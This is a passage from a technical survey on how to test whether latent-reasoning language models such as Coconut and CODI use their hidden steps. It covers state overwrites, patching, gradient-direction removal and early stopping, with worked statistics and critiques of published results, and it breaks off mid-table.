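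To compare two steps tested on the same questions, the evaluator needs to know how many answers change in only one of the two tests, which the steps' separate intervals don't show. Suppose overwriting h_3 changes 198 answers and overwriting h_5 changes 165. The intervals overlap, at 13.1% to 16.9% and 10.7% to 14.3%. If 140 answers change in both tests, 58 change only with h_3 and 25 only with h_5. McNemar's test gives a probability of about 0.0003 for a split at least this uneven, which is strong evidence that the flip rates differ. If only 25 answers change in both tests, the counts become 173 and 140, and the probability is about 0.06, which is weak evidence of a difference.

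Picking the step with the highest value after looking at all six adds a further bias, because the highest of several noisy values tends to be an overestimate. The evaluator can check for this by measuring that step again on questions that weren't used to pick it.

### The step profiles of Coconut and CODI

Li and colleagues applied the test to Coconut and CODI models with six latent steps, built on GPT-2, a 1-billion-parameter Llama and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen. They report most flip rates in charts, so the values here are approximate. Overwriting one state changes roughly 10% to 20% of the answers on GSM8K, sometimes more, and mostly less than 10% on CommonsenseQA. The flip rate varies across steps and often peaks at the middle ones. It is higher for Coconut than for CODI, and lower for stronger base models.

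Li and colleagues take the unevenness as evidence that latent steps do different parts of the work rather than each refining the same state a little further. This fits the profiles, but overwriting a state with zeros may disrupt some steps more than others for reasons unrelated to what they compute.

The gap between the data sets also has more than one possible explanation. Arithmetic questions may depend more on intermediate results than everyday-knowledge questions do. But a GSM8K answer can be any number, while CommonsenseQA has five options, so GSM8K leaves far more room for one wrong answer to change into another. Li and colleagues also had 385,620 training examples for GSM8K and only 8,096 for CommonsenseQA.

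CODI's flip rates may be lower partly because the layers between its steps turn the zeros into something closer to a normal input. Stronger base models may change fewer answers because they can work out more from the question alone, or because they keep several copies of each result. The flip rate cannot distinguish these explanations.

A peak at step 3 or 4 might also reflect the particular trained model more than the method. When Liang and Pan trained CODI on three-step chains with different random seeds and small architectures, most runs showed both intermediate results, but some showed only the later one. Li and colleagues used the official CODI models for GSM8K on GPT-2 and Llama and trained the rest themselves, so some of the differences between the models' profiles may come from differences between training runs.

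Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, report a pattern that seems to explain both the middle peak and Coconut's greater sensitivity. They recorded the six latent states of GPT-2 models on GSM8K and compared the lengths of successive moves from one state to the next:

λ(t) = ln( ‖h_{t+1} − h_t‖ / ‖h_t − h_{t−1}‖ )

A positive value means the moves are getting longer. CODI's values were negative at every step, and Coconut's had a sharp positive spike at step 3. If the spike meant Coconut amplifies disturbances there, overwriting a middle state should do unusual damage.

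However, λ is computed from an undisturbed run, so it doesn't measure how a disturbance grows. Coconut's move from the second state to the third was unusually short, and a short move followed by an ordinary one is enough to produce a spike in λ. For example, moves of length 10, 2 and 10 give λ = ln(10/2) = 1.6 at the third state. Duraipandian and colleagues acknowledge that linking these patterns to reasoning would require further causal tests.

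### Evidence that early steps matter most

In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) conclude instead that early latent vectors are "causal hubs" with an outsized influence on the answer. They study Coconut and CODI versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, again with six latent vectors, which they write z_1 to z_6. Their z_2 is the same vector as h_2.

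| Intervention | Answers changed | Change in log-probability of the target answer |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all six vectors | 10.7% | −0.15 |
| Keep z_1, remove the rest | 8.7% | −0.12 |
| Rotate z_2 towards a vector from a similar training example | 21.5% | +0.85 |
| Move z_2 in the direction that favours the correct answer | 24.1% | +1.02 |
| Replace all latent vectors with another question's | 2.5% | −0.05 |
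| Replace written reasoning with another question's | 95.0% | −4.51 |

Chang and colleagues base their claim about early vectors partly on the first two rows. They cut off the latent sequence after k vectors and found that the flip rate fell as k rose. But this would happen in almost any model that uses its latent vectors, because a larger k leaves fewer of them missing. Keeping all six vectors leaves the run undisturbed and produces no flips, so restoring the whole sequence lowers the flip rate by 10.7 points. Restoring z_1 accounts for 2.0 of those points and the other five vectors for the remaining 8.7, an average of 1.7 each, so by this measure z_1 is barely more important than the average vector.

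The two edits to z_2 change about twice as many answers as removing every vector does, and they multiply the probability of the target answer by about 2.3 and 2.8 on average. Both edits deliberately push z_2 towards a solution, so they show that an experimenter can steer the model by changing z_2. Showing that early vectors are better for steering would require making the same edits to later ones.

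These edits also show that you can't infer much about accuracy from a flip rate. When Chang and colleagues used the second edit to improve their models, accuracy on GSM8K rose by 0.4 to 1.8 points. If the edit also changed close to 24% of the answers in those runs, most of the changes must have either replaced one wrong answer with another or been corrections offset by new errors.

The transplant result fits less well with the idea of a causal hub. Replacing the whole latent sequence with another question's changed only 2.5% of answers, fewer than removing it did. Chang and colleagues describe this as the transfer of a reasoning plan, because 48.3% of cases shifted towards the other question's answer. If that figure counts the cases in which the other answer became more likely, chance alone would give about half. The small share of changed answers suggests that these models get most of the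 information they need from the question, and that the latent positions mainly need to hold vectors of the usual kind.

Li and colleagues and Chang and colleagues use different interventions, so their results do not directly conflict. Li and colleagues disturb one state and let all later steps run. Chang and colleagues remove a vector together with everything after it, so their curve does not isolate the effect of losing z_3. The models Chang and colleagues use are also larger, which probably lowers the flip rate. Overwriting each state in turn in these larger models would show whether the peak moves to the early steps.

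Liang and Pan have stronger evidence that early steps matter. Copying a state restored answers only at the begin marker and the first two latent positions. Swapping in states from a question with the same last number but a different intermediate result also changed the answer mainly at these positions. However, their two-step task has only one intermediate result to store, so the model has little left to do in the middle steps.

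*Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) finds an even stronger concentration in a model that can switch latent reasoning on and off, with nearly all the useful computation happening in the first transition into the latent block. The model assigns the exit marker a probability of about 1 at every latent step, so the later steps occur only because the block has a required minimum length. Which steps matter may therefore depend on how many the task needs and how training set the budget, and there may be no position that matters most in all latent reasoning models.

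### How influence travels between steps

The flip rate shows that a disturbance reached the final answer, but not where along the way its effects appeared. To trace them, Li and colleagues overwrite the state at step t, let the model run on to a later step s, and measure how far the answer probabilities at s have moved from those of the undisturbed run. They score the tokens of the correct answer in order, supplying each correct token before scoring the next, so that random differences in the generated text do not affect the result. The influence of step t at step s is the average divergence over the L tokens of the answer:

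W_{t,s} = (1/L) Σ_{j=1}^{L} D( p_base(· | a_1, …, a_{j−1}, x) ‖ p_int(· | a_1, …, a_{j−1}, x) )

Here a_1 to a_L are the answer tokens, and p_base and p_int are the probabilities read out at step s in the undisturbed and overwritten runs. For a budget of six steps, averaging over all questions gives a matrix with 15 entries, one for each pair in which t comes before s.

In the latent models, influence often skips steps, so overwriting an early state can affect the answer read out at a late step more than the answer read out at the next step. This happens more often in Coconut than in CODI. For comparison, Li and colleagues trained models on written reasoning, divided the text into steps and analysed the first six. In these models, influence ran mostly from each step to the next.

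They summarise each matrix with four measures, after scaling its entries to add up to 1. *Locality* is the share of influence between neighbouring steps, and *span* is the average distance that influence travels. *Early-out* is the share that starts at steps 1 and 2, and *late-in* is the share that arrives at steps 5 and 6. None of these has a natural baseline of zero, so it helps to work out what two simple patterns would give:

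| Measure | Equal influence, neighbours only | Equal influence, all 15 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Locality | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Span | 1.00 | 2.33 |
| Early-out | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Late-in | 0.40 | 0.60 |

A model in which every pair of steps had equal influence would have an early-out of 0.60, because steps 1 and 2 have more later steps to affect. A score of 0.60 is therefore not evidence that the first two steps dominate.

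Li and colleagues simplify these matrices further when they turn them into influence graphs. They drop any link weaker than a tenth of the strongest and keep only the strongest outgoing link for each step. If step 1 influenced steps 4 and 6 almost equally, the graph would show only the stronger link, so the full matrices are a better guide to how widely influence spreads.

A large W_{1,6} also doesn't prove that h_1 changed h_6. When the model reads out an answer at step 6, it can still attend to earlier positions, so the overwritten h_1 may affect the answer without passing through any later state. An evaluator could test this by overwriting h_1 and freezing h_2 to h_6 at their saved values. Any remaining divergence would come from the model attending directly to h_1.

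## Choosing the replacement state, and reading a result of no effect

Li and colleagues replaced a state with zeros to get every step profile they report. Other replacements could give different flip rates because they remove different information. On Walt's question, zeros remove everything in the state that favours the subtotal 28. The average state over many questions removes 28 but keeps whatever states at that step have in common, and a state from another question replaces 28 with a different subtotal.

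### What each replacement tests

| Replacement | What the evaluator writes | What a change in the answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The model needs some ordinary vector at this step |
| Global mean | μ | It needs more than an average latent state |
| Step mean | μ_t | It needs something specific to this question |
| Added noise | h_t + σε | It needs the state to be fairly exact |
| State from another question | h_t of the other question | It uses what the state holds about the question |
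| Clean state in a corrupted run | The original h_t, in a run on a different question | The state can bring back the original answer |

Here μ is the average latent state over all questions and steps, μ_t is the average at step t, ε is random noise with variance 1 in each entry, and σ sets its strength.

A state from another question is especially informative when the evaluator can predict its effect. Suppose the other question is the same except that Walt walks five times as far on Tuesday, so the subtotal is 4 + 20 = 24 and the answer is 41 − 24 = 17. If writing that question's states into the original run changes the answer from 13 to 17, the model has very probably read the subtotal from them. If the answer changes to an unrelated number such as 96, the states may only have disrupted the model.

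Adding noise to a state is a weaker test than the size of the noise suggests, because the noise spreads evenly over all the state's dimensions and the model may read only a few of them. In a state with 768 entries, noise of strength σ has a length of about σ√768, or 28σ. If the model reads only 12 dimensions, they receive about 12/768, or 1.6%, of the noise's squared length. The answer may then stay the same even when the noise is as long as the state itself.

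Replacing a latent state with its step mean removes more of the variance in some models than in others. Aswal and colleagues split the variance of the latent states into differences between steps, differences between questions, and a remainder that depends on both. The step mean keeps only the differences between steps.

| GPT-2 model | Variance removed by the step mean, ProsQA | Variance removed by the step mean, GSM8K |
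|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 77.4% | 75.0% |
| CODI | 10.2% | 94.4% |
| Pause-token control | 99.4% | 98.1% |
| Perturbed-curriculum control | 0.9% | 89.2% |

For the perturbed-curriculum model on ProsQA, the step mean is almost the same as the original state, so an unchanged answer would be unsurprising. But the global mean can be unlike any real state, because the model's states form a separate cluster for each step and an average over all the clusters can fall between them.

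Aswal and colleagues also tried several of these replacements on all the latent steps at once. On GSM8K, replacing every state with its step mean caused the largest loss of accuracy among the GPT-2 models. Adding noise scaled to the distance between the step mean and the global mean preserved accuracy. An evaluator who used only that noise would have concluded that these states hardly matter.

### Six replacements compared on one model

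Li and colleagues checked whether their step profiles depend on zeroing the state by comparing zeroing with five alternatives: the global mean, the step mean, noise added to the original state, and noise added to each of the two means. Replacements that changed the state substantially gave similar profiles across steps, while weaker or noisier ones mostly lowered the flip rates without changing the profile's shape. Claims that one step matters more than another therefore seem fairly safe, but a specific figure, such as a step changing 15% of answers, holds only for the replacement that produced it.

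The published comparison covers only CODI on the 1-billion-parameter Llama, with one heatmap for GSM8K and one for CommonsenseQA. It has no results for Coconut, where the choice of replacement state may matter more because the model receives the zeros unaltered.

Li and colleagues prefer zeros because they need no tuning, involve no randomness and apply in the same way to every model. They also say that the strength of the intervention doesn't depend on the length of a model's states. This is doubtful, because zeroing moves a state by its own length and so disturbs a model with long states more than one with short states. If the length also varies from step to step, this could affect the profile within a single model. Li and colleagues warn that strong interventions such as zeroing may push a model into states that it never produces.

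### When the replacement itself does the damage

A striking case comes from models that reason about images. Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, studied four methods that train a vision-language model to produce latent states in the middle of its answer. These states are meant to represent a helpful intermediate image, such as a close-up of the relevant part of a photograph. The evaluators replaced the whole latent block in several ways. One version of a model called Monet, tested before reinforcement learning, gave these results on GQA, a set of questions about photographs:

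| What fills the latent positions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Monet's own latent states | 70.2% |
| States computed from part of an unrelated image | 69.8% |
| Random noise | 41.7% |
| Zeros | 33.8% |
| Nothing (the block ends at once) | 33.1% |

Replacing Monet's latent states with zeros lowers accuracy by 36 points, but replacing them with states from an unrelated image changes it by at most half a point, even though those states contain nothing about the question's photograph. Monet evidently needs vectors of a familiar kind in those positions, and what they represent hardly matters. A test with zeros alone would have wrongly suggested that the information in the latent states contributes 36 points of accuracy. After reinforcement learning, accuracy stays between 74.5% and 75.5% under every replacement, including zeros.

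Zeros can also change how much a model attends to the latent positions. Viveiros and colleagues measured the share of attention that went from the text just after the latent block to the block itself. In the reinforcement-learned Monet, this share rose from 1.9% with the model's own states to 7.1% with zeros. In LanteRn, another of the four methods, it rose from 0.5% to 2.2%. Zeroing is therefore a poor substitute for removing a state, since the model may attend more to a zeroed position than to one holding its own state.

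Incomplete outputs can also make a model appear to depend on its latent steps. The version of Monet trained with reinforcement learning sometimes stopped before giving an answer when Viveiros and colleagues disturbed its latent block. They therefore added the opening words of a final answer and let the model complete them. Otherwise, they would have counted unfinished outputs as wrong answers.

### Why one harmless replacement outweighs several harmful ones

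Viveiros and colleagues argue that if accuracy stays the same when a model's latent states are replaced with ones that contain no information about the answer, the original states were not needed for that accuracy, even if other replacements lower it. A fall in accuracy under one replacement is harder to interpret, because the replacement may have removed useful information or given the model an input it can't handle. To show that a model depends on its latent states, an evaluator has to find that accuracy falls under every uninformative replacement, including at least one that resembles the model's normal states.

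Their statistical test follows this rule. For each replacement, they test whether the undisturbed model is more accurate on the same questions. They then keep the largest p-value across replacements, so a single harmless replacement blocks a finding of dependence. They did this for six trained models on each of three sets of image questions. None of the 18 resulting p-values was significant, and the smallest was 0.41.

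However, a non-significant result doesn't prove that there is no difference, particularly on a small test set. One of the three sets has 191 questions. Suppose the model answers 15 of them correctly only with the original states and 10 only with the replacement. The measured loss is 5/191, or 2.6 points, but its 95% interval runs from a gain of about 2.5 points to a loss of about 7.7. Each extra replacement tried also increases the chance that one will match the model's normal accuracy by luck, which biases the test towards finding no dependence.

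The evidence from VisCoT, with 3,000 questions, is firmer. For one method, ILVR, replacing the latent states with zeros lowered accuracy by 2.9 points and skipping the latent block lowered it by 2.2, both statistically significant. Replacing the states with those from an unrelated image left accuracy 1.3 points higher than normal. The two falls therefore look like damage caused by the interventions rather than the loss of information the model needed.

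The evaluator also has to check that the model produced latent states to replace. ILVR produced them for only 1.1% of the GQA questions, so the intervention had no effect on the rest. Its score of 83.9% under every condition is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

A result of no effect is more convincing if the same test can detect dependence where it exists. To check this, Viveiros and colleagues trained two LanteRn models. For the first, they masked the relevant part of each photograph, so the model could get that information only from latent states computed from the missing part. For the second, they used puzzles in which the model must rotate a Tetris-like shape and choose among four options, with a helper image that shows the rotated shape. In the table, "helper-image states" are vectors computed from the correct helper image and supplied to the model.

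| What fills the latent positions | Masked photographs | Rotated shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Helper-image states | 75% | 86% |
| States from an unrelated image | 61% | 30% |
| Random noise | 59% | 26% |
| Zeros | 59% | 25% |
| The model's own states | not reported | 33% |

Here every replacement, including the unrelated image, lowers accuracy by a similar amount. Damage is therefore unlikely to explain the drop, and these two models do use their latent positions.

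The problem in the last row is different. The model can use its latent positions well but can't fill them with anything useful. On the rotated shapes, its own states bring accuracy to only 33%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Replacing them lowers accuracy by at most 8 points, so an evaluator who tested only these states might wrongly conclude that the model ignores the positions. Its states for different puzzles are nearly the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, so swapping them between puzzles would barely change them. The chess model in Kshirsagar's experiments is a similar case.

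Supplying correct states can show whether a model makes no use of its latent positions or fills them with poor states. On VisCoT, helper-image states raised the accuracy of the unmodified models by at most 4 points, and sometimes not at all. Those models seem to have learned to work without the latent states. Viveiros and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which the helper image usually repeats a part of the photograph that the model can already see.

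These results all come from vision-language models, so the size of the effects may not carry over to arithmetic in text. Viveiros and colleagues cite a related result for Coconut from *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025), in which Zhang, Tang and colleagues found that latent tokens had limited influence on the answer. But those models were trained for logical reasoning and tested on world knowledge, where the latent steps may have had little to contribute.

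### Backup copies and group overwrites

Even a well-chosen replacement can fail to reveal that the model uses a state, if another state holds the same information. Suppose a model works out Walt's subtotal twice from the question, stores 28 in both h_2 and h_4, and subtracts whichever copy is intact from 41.

| States overwritten | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | 13 |
| h_2 | 13 |
| h_4 | 13 |
| h_2 and h_4 | Wrong |

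If the model did this on every question, both single flip rates would be 0 and the flip rate for the pair would be 1.

The pattern changes if the model copies 28 from h_2 to h_4 instead of working it out twice. Li and colleagues recompute everything after the overwritten step, so overwriting h_2 would also remove the copy from h_4 and change the answer. Overwriting h_4 alone would still not change the answer. To test whether h_4 can serve as a backup, the evaluator would overwrite h_2 while holding h_4 at its original value.

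Ordinary language models have such backups too. Aswal and colleagues cite work on this, including *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023), which describes self-repair, where one part of a model makes up for the loss of another.

The remedy is to overwrite pairs and larger groups of states. The evaluator runs the model, replaces each chosen state as the model reaches it, and lets the model compute the others. Let F_i(t) be 1 if overwriting step t changes the answer to question i, and 0 otherwise, and let F_i(t, s) be the same for steps t and s together. The share of questions on which the two states back each other up is then

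R_{t,s} = (1/N) Σ_i F_i(t, s) · (1 − F_i(t)) · (1 − F_i(s))

This counts only answers that survive each single overwrite but not the double one. In the invented model, R_{2,4} is 1.

Six steps can form 63 groups, from single states to the whole block, and 15 of these are pairs. Testing every group on GSM8K's 1,319 questions takes 83,097 runs. This would take about six hours on one processor at 0.27 seconds per question, the speed Shen and colleagues measured for CODI on Llama. With 20 steps there are over a million groups, so an evaluator would have to test only pairs and groups of neighbouring steps.

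Damage is a concern again when overwriting larger groups, since two unfamiliar vectors may disrupt the model even if one does not. A useful check is to repeat the double overwrite with states from another question and see whether the answer changes to the one those states should produce. In Walt's case, replacing both copies of 28 with 24 should give 17.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that they edited only one step at a time. Their low flip rates on CommonsenseQA could therefore mean that the model barely uses its latent steps there, or that several steps hold the same information. Viveiros and colleagues replaced the whole latent block together, so no other latent step could supply the missing information, but the model could still have recovered it from the question.

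### Restoring states in a run on another question

*Causal tracing* removes that backup. Aswal and colleagues used it on GSM8K and in the ProsQA test where they copied latent states from one question's run into another's. The clean run is on the original question, and the corrupted run is on a partner question with a different answer. The patched run repeats the corrupted run with one or more internal states copied in from the clean run.

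They compared the probabilities of the answer tokens in the corrupted and patched runs with those in the clean run, using the KL divergence and skipping fixed wording such as "The answer is:". The *indirect effect* of the copied states is

IE = 1 − D_patched / D_corrupted

where D_corrupted is the average divergence of the corrupted run from the clean run and D_patched is that of the patched run. If the divergence falls from 10 to 3, the indirect effect is 0.7. A value of 1 means that the copied states fully restore the clean output, 0 means that they restore nothing, and a negative value means that they make it worse.

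The next table applies this formula to the average divergences that Aswal and colleagues report for GPT-2 on GSM8K.

| GPT-2 model | Best single latent step | All latent steps together | All question positions together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Perturbed-curriculum control | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| CODI | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Pause-token control | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

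Restoring all the latent steps brings back far more of the output than restoring any one of them. In Coconut, it also brings back more than restoring the question does. This is good evidence that latent positions carry information the model uses for arithmetic, and testing single steps would understate how much. On ProsQA, by contrast, restoring Coconut's question positions brings back 0.90 of the output, while restoring its latent steps brings back only 0.07.

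The single-step values for Coconut add up to 1.8, far more than the 0.69 for all six steps together. The steps must therefore overlap in much of what they restore, either because they hold the same information or because an early state passes it on to later ones.

Overwriting and restoring can each miss a state that matters. Overwriting one of two states has no effect if either is enough for the answer, and restoring one has no effect if the answer needs both. Using both tests on pairs of states helps to tell these arrangements apart.

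The pause-token model feeds no state back, yet patching its thought positions restores 0.43 of the output. These positions can gather information from the question through attention, and the patch copies that information with the rest of their internal state. A high indirect effect in the table therefore shows that information passes through a position, but not that the model reasons step by step there.

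The effects also differ on a larger model, Llama-3.2-1B, where the same calculation for all latent steps gives 0.29 for CODI, 0.20 for Coconut, 0.14 for the perturbed-curriculum control and 0.47 for the pause-token control. Aswal and colleagues describe recovery on this model as strong for CODI and negligible for the other three, which is hard to reconcile with these averages, at least for the pause-token control. The lower value for Coconut fits Chang and colleagues' finding that, in still larger models, the answer rarely changed when they replaced the whole latent sequence with one from another question.

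Researchers have also used patching to study what particular CODI states contain. Aswal and colleagues describe Cywiński and colleagues' 2025 post as part of a line of work arguing that these states store operands and intermediate results for later steps, but they consider the evidence mostly observational and largely limited to one task.

### Removing only the part of a state that matters

All the replacements so far treat a state as a unit. Aswal and colleagues also tested which part of a state affects the answer, with the experiment that found about 12 sensitive directions in Coconut's states on ProsQA. For each question i, they calculated the gradient of the model's error with respect to the latent state at step t. This vector shows which small changes to the state would affect the error most. They stacked the gradients for all questions into a matrix and used singular value decomposition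 to find the few directions that account for 95% of their total squared length. With these directions as the columns of a matrix B_t, the intervention is

h_t ← h_t + (α − 1) B_t B_tᵀ h_t

The term B_t B_tᵀ h_t is the part of the state that lies along the sensitive directions, and α scales it. The table compares GSM8K accuracy after removing that part (α = 0) with accuracy after removing an equal number of random directions. The number of directions is an average over steps.

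| GPT-2 model | Sensitive directions, out of 768 | Undisturbed | Sensitive directions removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 127 | 35.7% | 9.2% | 34.6% |
| CODI | 36 | 41.8% | 35.7% | 41.6% |
| Pause-token control | 142 | 26.4% | 23.6% | 26.4% |
| Perturbed-curriculum control | 122 | 30.8% | 9.9% | 28.9% |

Removing about a sixth of the directions lowers Coconut's score by 26.5 points, nearly as much as the 28 points lost by removing the whole latent block. The random control lowers it by 1.1 points, so the loss depends on which directions the evaluator removes. The result hardly changes when the gradients come from the model's own predicted answer instead of the correct one. Removing CODI's sensitive directions lowers its score by 6 points, about a third of its loss without any latent steps, so these directions explain much less of its dependence on the latent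 steps.

The perturbed-curriculum model is another example of how a partial edit can mislead. Removing the sensitive directions lowered its accuracy by 21 points, but removing its latent steps altogether raised it, so the model does worse with damaged states than with none.

The results of amplification depend on the factor used. Multiplying the sensitive part of CODI's states by 1.5 changed 17.7% of its answers, compared with 7.6% for random directions. At a factor of 10 the order reversed, with 37.5% for the sensitive directions and 58.2% for the random ones, and at 50 the random directions changed 94.0%. The order also reversed for Coconut. Amplifying by large factors therefore seems to measure how easily unfamiliar states disrupt the model. Aswal and colleagues raise this possibility for the pause-token control on Llama, whose ProsQA answers barely changed until a sudden jump at a factor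 of 100. They cite Grant and colleagues (2026) on how interventions can push a network into states it doesn't normally produce.

Aswal and colleagues conclude that the influence of latent states is a matter of degree, and that asking whether a model "uses" them is too simple. The removals and small amplifications on arithmetic support this well. The evidence is weaker for ProsQA, where it comes mainly from large amplifications.

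## Measuring how many steps are enough by stopping early

Early stopping makes the model answer after k latent steps, for every k from 0 to the full budget T. This measures how many steps are enough for the correct answer, which overwriting a state can't show.

The method comes from research on written reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's written reasoning leads to its answer or merely justifies one already settled. They cut off each chain of reasoning after each sentence in turn and prompted the model to answer from what remained, a test known as early answering. If the answer stopped changing well before the end of the chain, the later sentences probably did not affect it.

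For a latent reasoning model, the test runs like this:

1. Run the question with the full budget and save the answer.
2. For each k from 0 to T, place the end marker directly after latent step k. At k = 0 it follows the begin marker.
3. Supply the opening words of the answer, such as "The answer is:" for CODI, and decode without randomness.
4. Check that stopping after step T gives the saved answer. If it doesn't, the evaluator has changed something besides the number of steps.

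A single run can test all seven stopping points. *CALM* (2026), which studies written reasoning, generates its trial answers on a separate branch and leaves the main run unchanged. In a latent model, the evaluator can copy the stored keys and values after each step, add the end marker to the copy and decode from there. With a budget of six steps, this takes six latent steps per question instead of 0 + 1 + … + 6 = 21.

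Supplying the opening words of the answer can change the result. Hao and colleagues moved the end marker in a Coconut model on ProsQA to vary the number of latent steps, k, from 0 to 6 without changing the weights, but they let the model write out the remaining reasoning before it answered. Accuracy rose with k, which they took as a sign that the latent steps were searching the network of categories. In one example, the model wrote a path to an irrelevant category after one latent step and solved the problem after two. However, the runs with the fewest latent steps also had the most written reasoning, which GPT-2 does badly on this data set, so accuracy could have risen because the model wrote less of it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe, who forced an immediate answer in their own experiment, believe that Hao and colleagues would have found no need for latent steps if they had done the same.

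### Five ways to score the early answers

Let a_i(k) be the model's answer to question i after k steps, a_i(T) its full-budget answer, and y_i* the correct answer. Researchers summarise the early answers in several ways:

- *First hit* is the smallest k at which the early answer is correct: k_i = min{k : a_i(k) = y_i*}. If no early answer is correct, k_i = ∞.
- The *cumulative solved share* is the share of questions with a first hit at or before step k: S(k) = (1/N) Σ_i 1[k_i ≤ k].
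- *Plain accuracy* is the share of questions answered correctly at step k itself: A(k) = (1/N) Σ_i 1[a_i(k) = y_i*].
- *First match* is the smallest k at which the early answer equals the full-budget answer: min{k : a_i(k) = a_i(T)}.
- *Stable match* is the smallest k from which the answer no longer changes: min{k : a_i(j) = a_i(T) for every j from k to T}.

Suppose the correct answer to a multiple-choice question is B, and the model gives these early answers:

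| Latent steps taken | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | D | B | A | B | B | B | B |

The first hit and the first match are both 1 because B, which is also the full-budget answer, first appears at step 1. The stable match is 3 because the model switches to A at step 2 before returning to B. The question counts towards S(k) from step 1 onwards but not towards A(2).

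If the correct answer were A, the first hit would be 2, and both matches would stay the same because they compare the model's answers only with each other. The question would count as solved in S(6) even though the model's full-budget answer was wrong.

*Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (2025) measures a counterpart of stable match in written reasoning, the proportion of a written chain that a model needs before its answer stops changing. The most common values were near 0 on the factual questions in Natural Questions, around 0.8 on GSM8K and near 0.9 on the hardest science and competition mathematics questions. Some tasks therefore need almost no intermediate reasoning, even when the model writes it out.

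Stability can only be measured within the step budget. If the budget is six steps and the answer changes between steps 5 and 6, the stable match is 6 by definition, although a seventh step might have changed the answer again.

### Why the cumulative share overstates sufficiency

S(k) cannot decrease as k increases, because once the model has answered a question correctly, the question counts as solved at every later step, even if the model switches to a wrong answer. The difference S(k) − A(k) is therefore the share of questions that the model answered correctly at some earlier step but gets wrong at step k. If S(6) is 62% and A(6) is 50%, the model gets 12% of the questions wrong at step 6 after answering them correctly at an earlier step.

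Lucky answers also accumulate. Suppose a model makes an independent guess among five options at each of six steps. Its plain accuracy stays at 20%, but the chance of at least one correct guess is

1 − (4/5)^6 = 0.738,

so S(6) would be 73.8%. With two options, it would be 1 − (1/2)^6, or 98.4%, while plain accuracy stayed at 50%.

These numbers illustrate the problem but do not estimate its size in real models. A model's early answers to the same question come from the same weights and from states that build on each other, so they are correlated and often identical. They therefore give the model fewer chances to be right by luck than independent guesses would.

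On open-ended arithmetic, a blind guess would almost never be correct, but the correct answer often scores highly even when the model gets the question wrong. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found it among the ten highest-scoring tokens at the answer position for 46.5% to 56.0% of the GSM8K questions their models got wrong. When the correct number is already close to the top, a small shift in the scores at one stopping point could put it first, and S(k) would count it from then on.

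On multiple-choice questions, an evaluator can check whether correct early answers are just luck by looking at the questions whose full-budget answer is wrong. With five options, excluding that wrong answer leaves the correct option and three other wrong ones. If the model's early answer is the correct option about as often as it is each of those three, the correct early answers are probably luck. If it is the correct option much more often, the model had some information about the answer and later lost it.

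In written reasoning, the credit for lost answers can be large. *ThinkBrake* (2025) stopped Qwen3-4B-Thinking at every sentence boundary and counted a question as solved if any of the resulting answers was correct. With this hindsight, the error rate on mathematics fell to 6%, and 61% of failures on problems from the AIME competition were recovered. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing explains little of this. But a model that switches between two candidate answers will often give the right one at some point, and without the answer key, nobody would know where to stop. S(T) relies on the same hindsight, so it is an upper limit on what a stopping rule could achieve with these early answers.

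### Why the count has to start at zero

Li and colleagues define the first hit over k = 1 to T, so their S(1) includes both the questions the model could answer with no latent steps and those it could answer only after the first.

When Aswal and colleagues removed all the latent steps, Coconut on GPT-2 kept nearly all its accuracy on ProsQA but lost most of it on GSM8K. A ProsQA curve that began at k = 1 would probably start close to 98%, which could suggest that a single latent step solves the search, even though the model does nearly as well with none. On GSM8K, most of a high accuracy at k = 1 would be a gain over k = 0. The curve needs a point at k = 0 to distinguish these two cases.

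Including k = 0 gives the model one more chance to be right by luck. For the model that guesses among five options, the cumulative share would rise from 73.8% after six answers to 79.0% after seven. Plain accuracy doesn't have this problem, and A(1) − A(0) is the net gain from the first step.

### Fast saturation on everyday knowledge, slower gains on arithmetic

Li and colleagues stopped Coconut and CODI models early on CommonsenseQA and GSM8K and plotted S(k). On CommonsenseQA, the curves typically rose quickly over the first few steps and then levelled off. On GSM8K, they often kept rising, in several cases up to step 6. Curves for stronger base models started higher and levelled off sooner. The curves did not differ consistently between Coconut and CODI.

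The flat part of the CommonsenseQA curves is more informative than the rise. If the models had guessed independently at every step, S(k) would still have risen by 6.6 points at step 6. A flat curve means that few questions get their first correct answer that late, whether by luck or not. Plain accuracy could still fall while S(k) stays flat.

The continued rise on GSM8K is harder to interpret. The later steps may compute intermediate results that the answer needs, or the answer may keep changing and occasionally be correct by chance. Plotting A(k) beside S(k) would help separate these explanations, because only useful steps should raise plain accuracy, A(k).

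Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to the additional latent computation that arithmetic can use. The form of the answer may also contribute, as it may to the gap in flip rates between these data sets. Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) show in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* that the answer's form can matter even when the problems are the same. They trained one GPT-2 Coconut model to produce numerical answers to GSM8K problems and another to choose between the correct answer and a distractor. At successive points in training, they replaced all the latent states with random vectors of matched length. As training went on, this changed a larger share of the first model's answers and a smaller share of the second's.

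This test overwrote the whole latent block, so it doesn't show how many steps either model needed. It shows that a model can come to depend less on its latent states when it only has to choose between options. An early plateau on a multiple-choice test may therefore be due as much to the options as to the subject.

### Almost no steps on logic, some on arithmetic

Dilgren and Wiegreffe stopped Coconut and CODI models after k = 0 to 5 latent steps and compared each answer with the one after all six, measuring both first and stable match. For comparison, they removed whole steps from the end of the reasoning in models that reason in words. The table gives first match and then stable match, each as an average percentage of the full reasoning. Their GSM8K test uses 1,194 questions, because they left out those whose reference solution doesn't end in the correct answer.

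| Base model and data set | Written reasoning | Coconut | CODI |
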